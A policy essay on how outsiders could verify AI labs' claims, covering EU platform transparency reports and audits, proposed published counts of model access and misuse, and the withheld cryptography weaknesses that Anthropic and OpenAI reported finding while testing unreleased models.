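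The European Commission then adopted standard templates, which platforms had to use for data from July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. Platforms also have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own reports. Many of the records were inconsistent, and X's were the worst. Because both sets of figures came from the same companies, this method can catch careless reporting but can't detect false information that a company repeats in both places.

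The law also requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Under the Commission's rules, an auditor judges each obligation separately, and one failure makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms therefore received a negative opinion although they had met most of their obligations, so the overall opinion is less useful than the conclusions on each obligation. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on points that the Commission was already investigating, where readers had most reason to want one.

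### Counts that AI labs could publish

The table lists figures that would give little help to an attacker, with parties that could hold a matching record.

| Count | Who could hold a matching figure | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and refusals in each tier | The US government, for new applicants to Anthropic's Specialized tier | No match for the lower tiers |
| Organizations and people with access on a given day | The organizations, for their own users | Clients who use the model through another company's product |
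| Members suspended for misuse, and accounts reviewed | An auditor with confidential access | Depends on how hard the lab looks |
| Referrals to law enforcement | A single agency, if labs sent them all there | Police may receive other reports of the same case |
| Confirmed cases of unauthorized access | The vendor or partner concerned; a regulator | The legal definition may be too narrow |
| Findings withheld as too dangerous | The agency that received them | The agency may want secrecy too |

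A lab could publish the first two rows right away. The others would be more useful if Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed on what counts as misuse or unauthorized access. Otherwise the lab with the broader definition would report more cases and look worse.

Even the last row would help outsiders check claims like OpenAI's that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced. OpenAI has good reason not to publish those exploits, but if it gave them to a government agency, the agency could confirm the number without revealing any of them.

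### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government but would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them.

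The public can be confident that the labs disclosed something. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies confirmed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, an outside cryptographer called such a warning quite rare. Eight technology companies supported the advice, but their support does not show that they examined the findings.

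The severity of the findings is much less certain. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they consulted the companies in reaching that view, so it isn't a fully independent judgment. Their wording also doesn't rule out an attack that is practical against a few targets. NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this statement appears to concern a different set of results, which Anthropic had published.

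Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance. In it, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but accepts larger versions of RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, inferred from details like these that the secret may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks far too slow to carry out. The two clues are consistent, but the guidance supports Valsorda's inference less than it seems to. The NSA doesn't approve any of the listed methods for classified systems anyway, and it doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has weakened them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

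*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how this uncertainty caused Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies to plunge and led a US official to say that people didn't need to hoard food. The experts who could have corrected the rumors mostly kept quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and used them. Nobody outside the government can check that, and it is hard to rely on the NSA as the only source on a code's weaknesses when its job includes breaking codes.

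Anthropic handled its published cryptography results differently. They concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. Anthropic sent the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. On the day of publication, those cryptographers released the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) report *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG explained that the running time of the new quantum attack grows roughly as n^(p(k) · log n), where n is the size of each component of the system, k is the number of components and p is a polynomial. This grows much more slowly with n than experts had expected. But the current standards keep n at 256 and add security by raising k, so the attack is impractical against them. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations.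 An outsider who had read only that an AI had found an attack on post-quantum encryption could learn within a day that the standards were still safe to use.

CIRG also asked the labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. The same request applies to the secret findings. If a model attacked ten systems for a month and weakened one, knowing which nine resisted would help anyone choosing a replacement, though a full list could reveal the tenth by elimination.

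The labs have a much stronger case for withholding the method than for withholding the name of the weak system. They have a serious argument for keeping both secret, since replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years and even naming the system would show other people with capable models where to search. But P-256 is already rumored to be the weak system, and companies deciding what to replace first need to know whether the rumors are right.

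Some ways of proving a finding would reveal the name. For example, a lab that could factor large numbers could prove it by factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers published in 1991, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying. A zero-knowledge proof would also reveal the name, because it has to state what is being proved. Neither method would work well for a weakness that is still only theoretical. Publishing a hash of each lab's technical report would reveal nothing, but it would come too late to prove that the two labs made their discoveries separately, since they may have discussed their findings before issuing a joint statement.

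A panel like CIRG could do more by reading both reports in confidence and then saying publicly whether the weaknesses are real, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, and whether "not an immediate threat" is a fair description. Ideally, some members would come from outside the United States, and none would depend on the labs or the NSA for income.

Outsiders can already partly check one promise in the joint statement. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. Anyone can connect to the companies' websites and see which encryption methods the sites offer, but not which ones the companies use internally. The labs gave no comparable date for publishing the findings. They could commit to either publishing the details in July 2027, when their own migration should be over, or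 explaining then why they still can't.
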